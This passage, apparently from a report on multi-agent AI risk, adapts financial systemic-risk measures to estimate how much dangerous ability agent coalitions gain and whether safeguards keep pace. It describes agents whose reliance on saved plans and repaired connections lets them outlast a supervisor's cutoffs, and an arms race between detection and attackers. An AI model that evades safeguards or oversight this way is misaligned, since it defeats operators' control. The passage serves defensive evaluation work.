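The study may also understate what networks can do. Equal budgets make the comparison between set-ups fair, but a real network can have far more computing power than one agent. Nearly all the teams used models of the same family, so the study barely tested teams of complementary specialists. The models date from 2025, and the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences in those tests are weak evidence.

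Teams left to organise themselves can do worse than their best member, so that member's score can overestimate what the team can do. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four models discuss a question for four rounds and then vote. On five question-answering benchmarks, the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's.

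*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that a general capability index explained 85% of the variation in teamwork scores across 17 models, although the model with the highest index, Claude Opus 5.5, ranked fourth in teamwork. This comparison between models is evidence that single-agent tests can help predict which model makes the better teammate, but such tests can still be a poor guide to what a particular team will achieve on a particular task.

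The result also depends on how a group chooses between its members' answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 small open models on school mathematics problems. A single agent got 34% right. Among 30 copies, at least one was right on 54% of the problems, but voting gained almost nothing, because the most common answer was usually the one a single agent would have given. To reach 54%, the group would need a way to recognise the right answer. This is easy for a break-in, because the attempt either works or fails. For such tasks, a supervisor should count a group as capable if any member succeeds.

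### The gain when an agent joins

The counterpart of ΔCoVaR for ability compares a group with and without one agent:

gain from agent i = ability of the group with i − ability of the group without i

The gain from adding the third specialist, C, is 73 percentage points if A and B are both present, and zero if either is missing. The Shapley value would give each specialist about 24 points. That may be a fair way to divide responsibility, but a platform deciding whether to admit C needs to know whether A and B are already there. The gain can also be negative, as it was for most of the teams that planned in Minecraft.

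An operator can calculate this today for its own agents, on tasks that a program can grade. The main burden is the number of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 70%, the operator needs about 350 runs with the agent and another 350 without it.

The operator also has to separate the effect of the new agent's skills from that of the extra computing it brings. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let agents read one another's answers and revise their own, accuracy on the school problems rose by 26.5 points with one other agent and 26.6 with 29. Much of the gain probably came from the chance to reason before revising, because the instructions had asked for the first answer before any reasoning. A single agent with five times the usual computing budget improved by 12.4 points. A fair comparison therefore gives the smaller group the same total budget as the larger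 one. To show how dangerous the network is in practice, the operator should also report the gain without that adjustment.

### Safeguards relative to ability

A counterpart of SRISK for ability could be

shortfall = hardest attack the network can complete − hardest attack the safeguards have withstood

A network's ability to attack and the strength of its safeguards must be measured in the same unit, which could be the time a skilled person would need to carry out an attack. Suppose a network can complete attacks that would take a person 12 hours, and its safeguards have stopped attacks of up to 16 hours, which leaves a surplus of 4 hours. If a better coordinator doubles the network's ability to 24 hours, the surplus becomes a shortfall of 8 hours. The stress in this test is better coordination among the agents, whereas SRISK assumes a market crash.

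Safeguards can also weaken without anyone changing them. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) describes agents that at first need fresh routes to complete a job and later rely on saved plans and repaired connections. A supervisor who could at first stop them by cutting off new routes may later be unable to. The paper is a research proposal and does not measure how often this happens, but the possibility is a reason to repeat the safeguard tests after a network has been running for some time.

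In a mathematical model of an arms race, Nagaraj and Lee find that detection must improve as attackers become more capable, while removing a dangerous permission remains effective against that route of attack however capable they become. A shortfall measured in hours is therefore a better gauge of monitoring and review than of removed permissions. Their model does, however, allow more capable attackers to open new routes.

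An operator can already use a sandbox (a closed test environment) to estimate both what a team of agents can do and what the safeguards can stop, at least for attacks on software. The estimate for the safeguards is only a lower bound, because safeguards that stopped a 16-hour attack might also have stopped a 40-hour one. Underestimating the safeguards errs on the side of caution. It would be more dangerous to test them against single agents and then compare the result with the ability of a team.

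### Searching for the strongest coalition

The specialists are easy to find once someone suspects them, but 100 agents can form 161,700 different groups of three and 3.9 million groups of four. Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to track the hardest tasks that the best coalitions can complete, which requires finding those coalitions first.

The supply-chain study had the same difficulty. In a random sample of two million pairs of firms, no pair's joint failure was both strongly amplified and damaging enough to cut national output by more than 1%. Choosing the largest firms would not have worked either. In Ecuador's seafood supply chain, the network's output falls by 6.7% if the two largest cargo handlers fail together, but by 35% if the largest and fifth-largest do.

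Fialkowski and colleagues instead simulated the failure of hundreds of firms at once. If a set did at least three times the damage of its members' separate failures, they removed one firm at a time and kept only the firms whose removal reduced the damage by at least 10%. They found 28 pairs, 10 groups of three and one group of four that would each cut national output by more than 90% if they failed together, although none of their firms would cut it by more than 10% by failing alone. With 100,000 sets of 500 firms, any given pair had about a 97% chance of appearing together in at least one set, but a given group of three had only about a 2% chance.

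A tester could run this search in reverse for agents, by giving a dangerous task to large random groups and then removing agents from the groups that succeed. With 100 agents, 24 random groups of 50 would have about a 95% chance of including A, B and C together. Each successful group would then need dozens more tests to find which members the task requires, but the total would still be far below the 161,700 trials needed to test every group of three.

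In the supply-chain model, more failed firms never reduce the damage, but adding agents can make a team less capable. Pappu and colleagues found that larger teams diluted their experts' knowledge more. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested systems of one to seven agents on command-line tasks and found the best results at intermediate complexity. A group of 50 agents might therefore fail at a task that three specialists within it could do alone, and the search would discard the group. Spera's rules have the same problem, since in that model extra members never get in the way.

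It would probably work better to test each agent on separate skills, use rules like Spera's to identify promising small groups, and run only those groups. Each group would need several attempts. In the command-line study, fewer than half of the solved tasks were solved consistently from run to run. If a group succeeds 20% of the time, three attempts will all fail about half the time, and its ability will be missed. It takes 14 attempts to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

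*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all of a network's agents in their intended configuration and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. This shows what the network does now, while the coalition search shows what it might do if someone organised it better. An operator with a few dozen agents and a list of dangerous tasks could do both today. Neither is possible yet for a network whose agents belong to many companies, unless the owners agree to put copies of them in the same sandbox.
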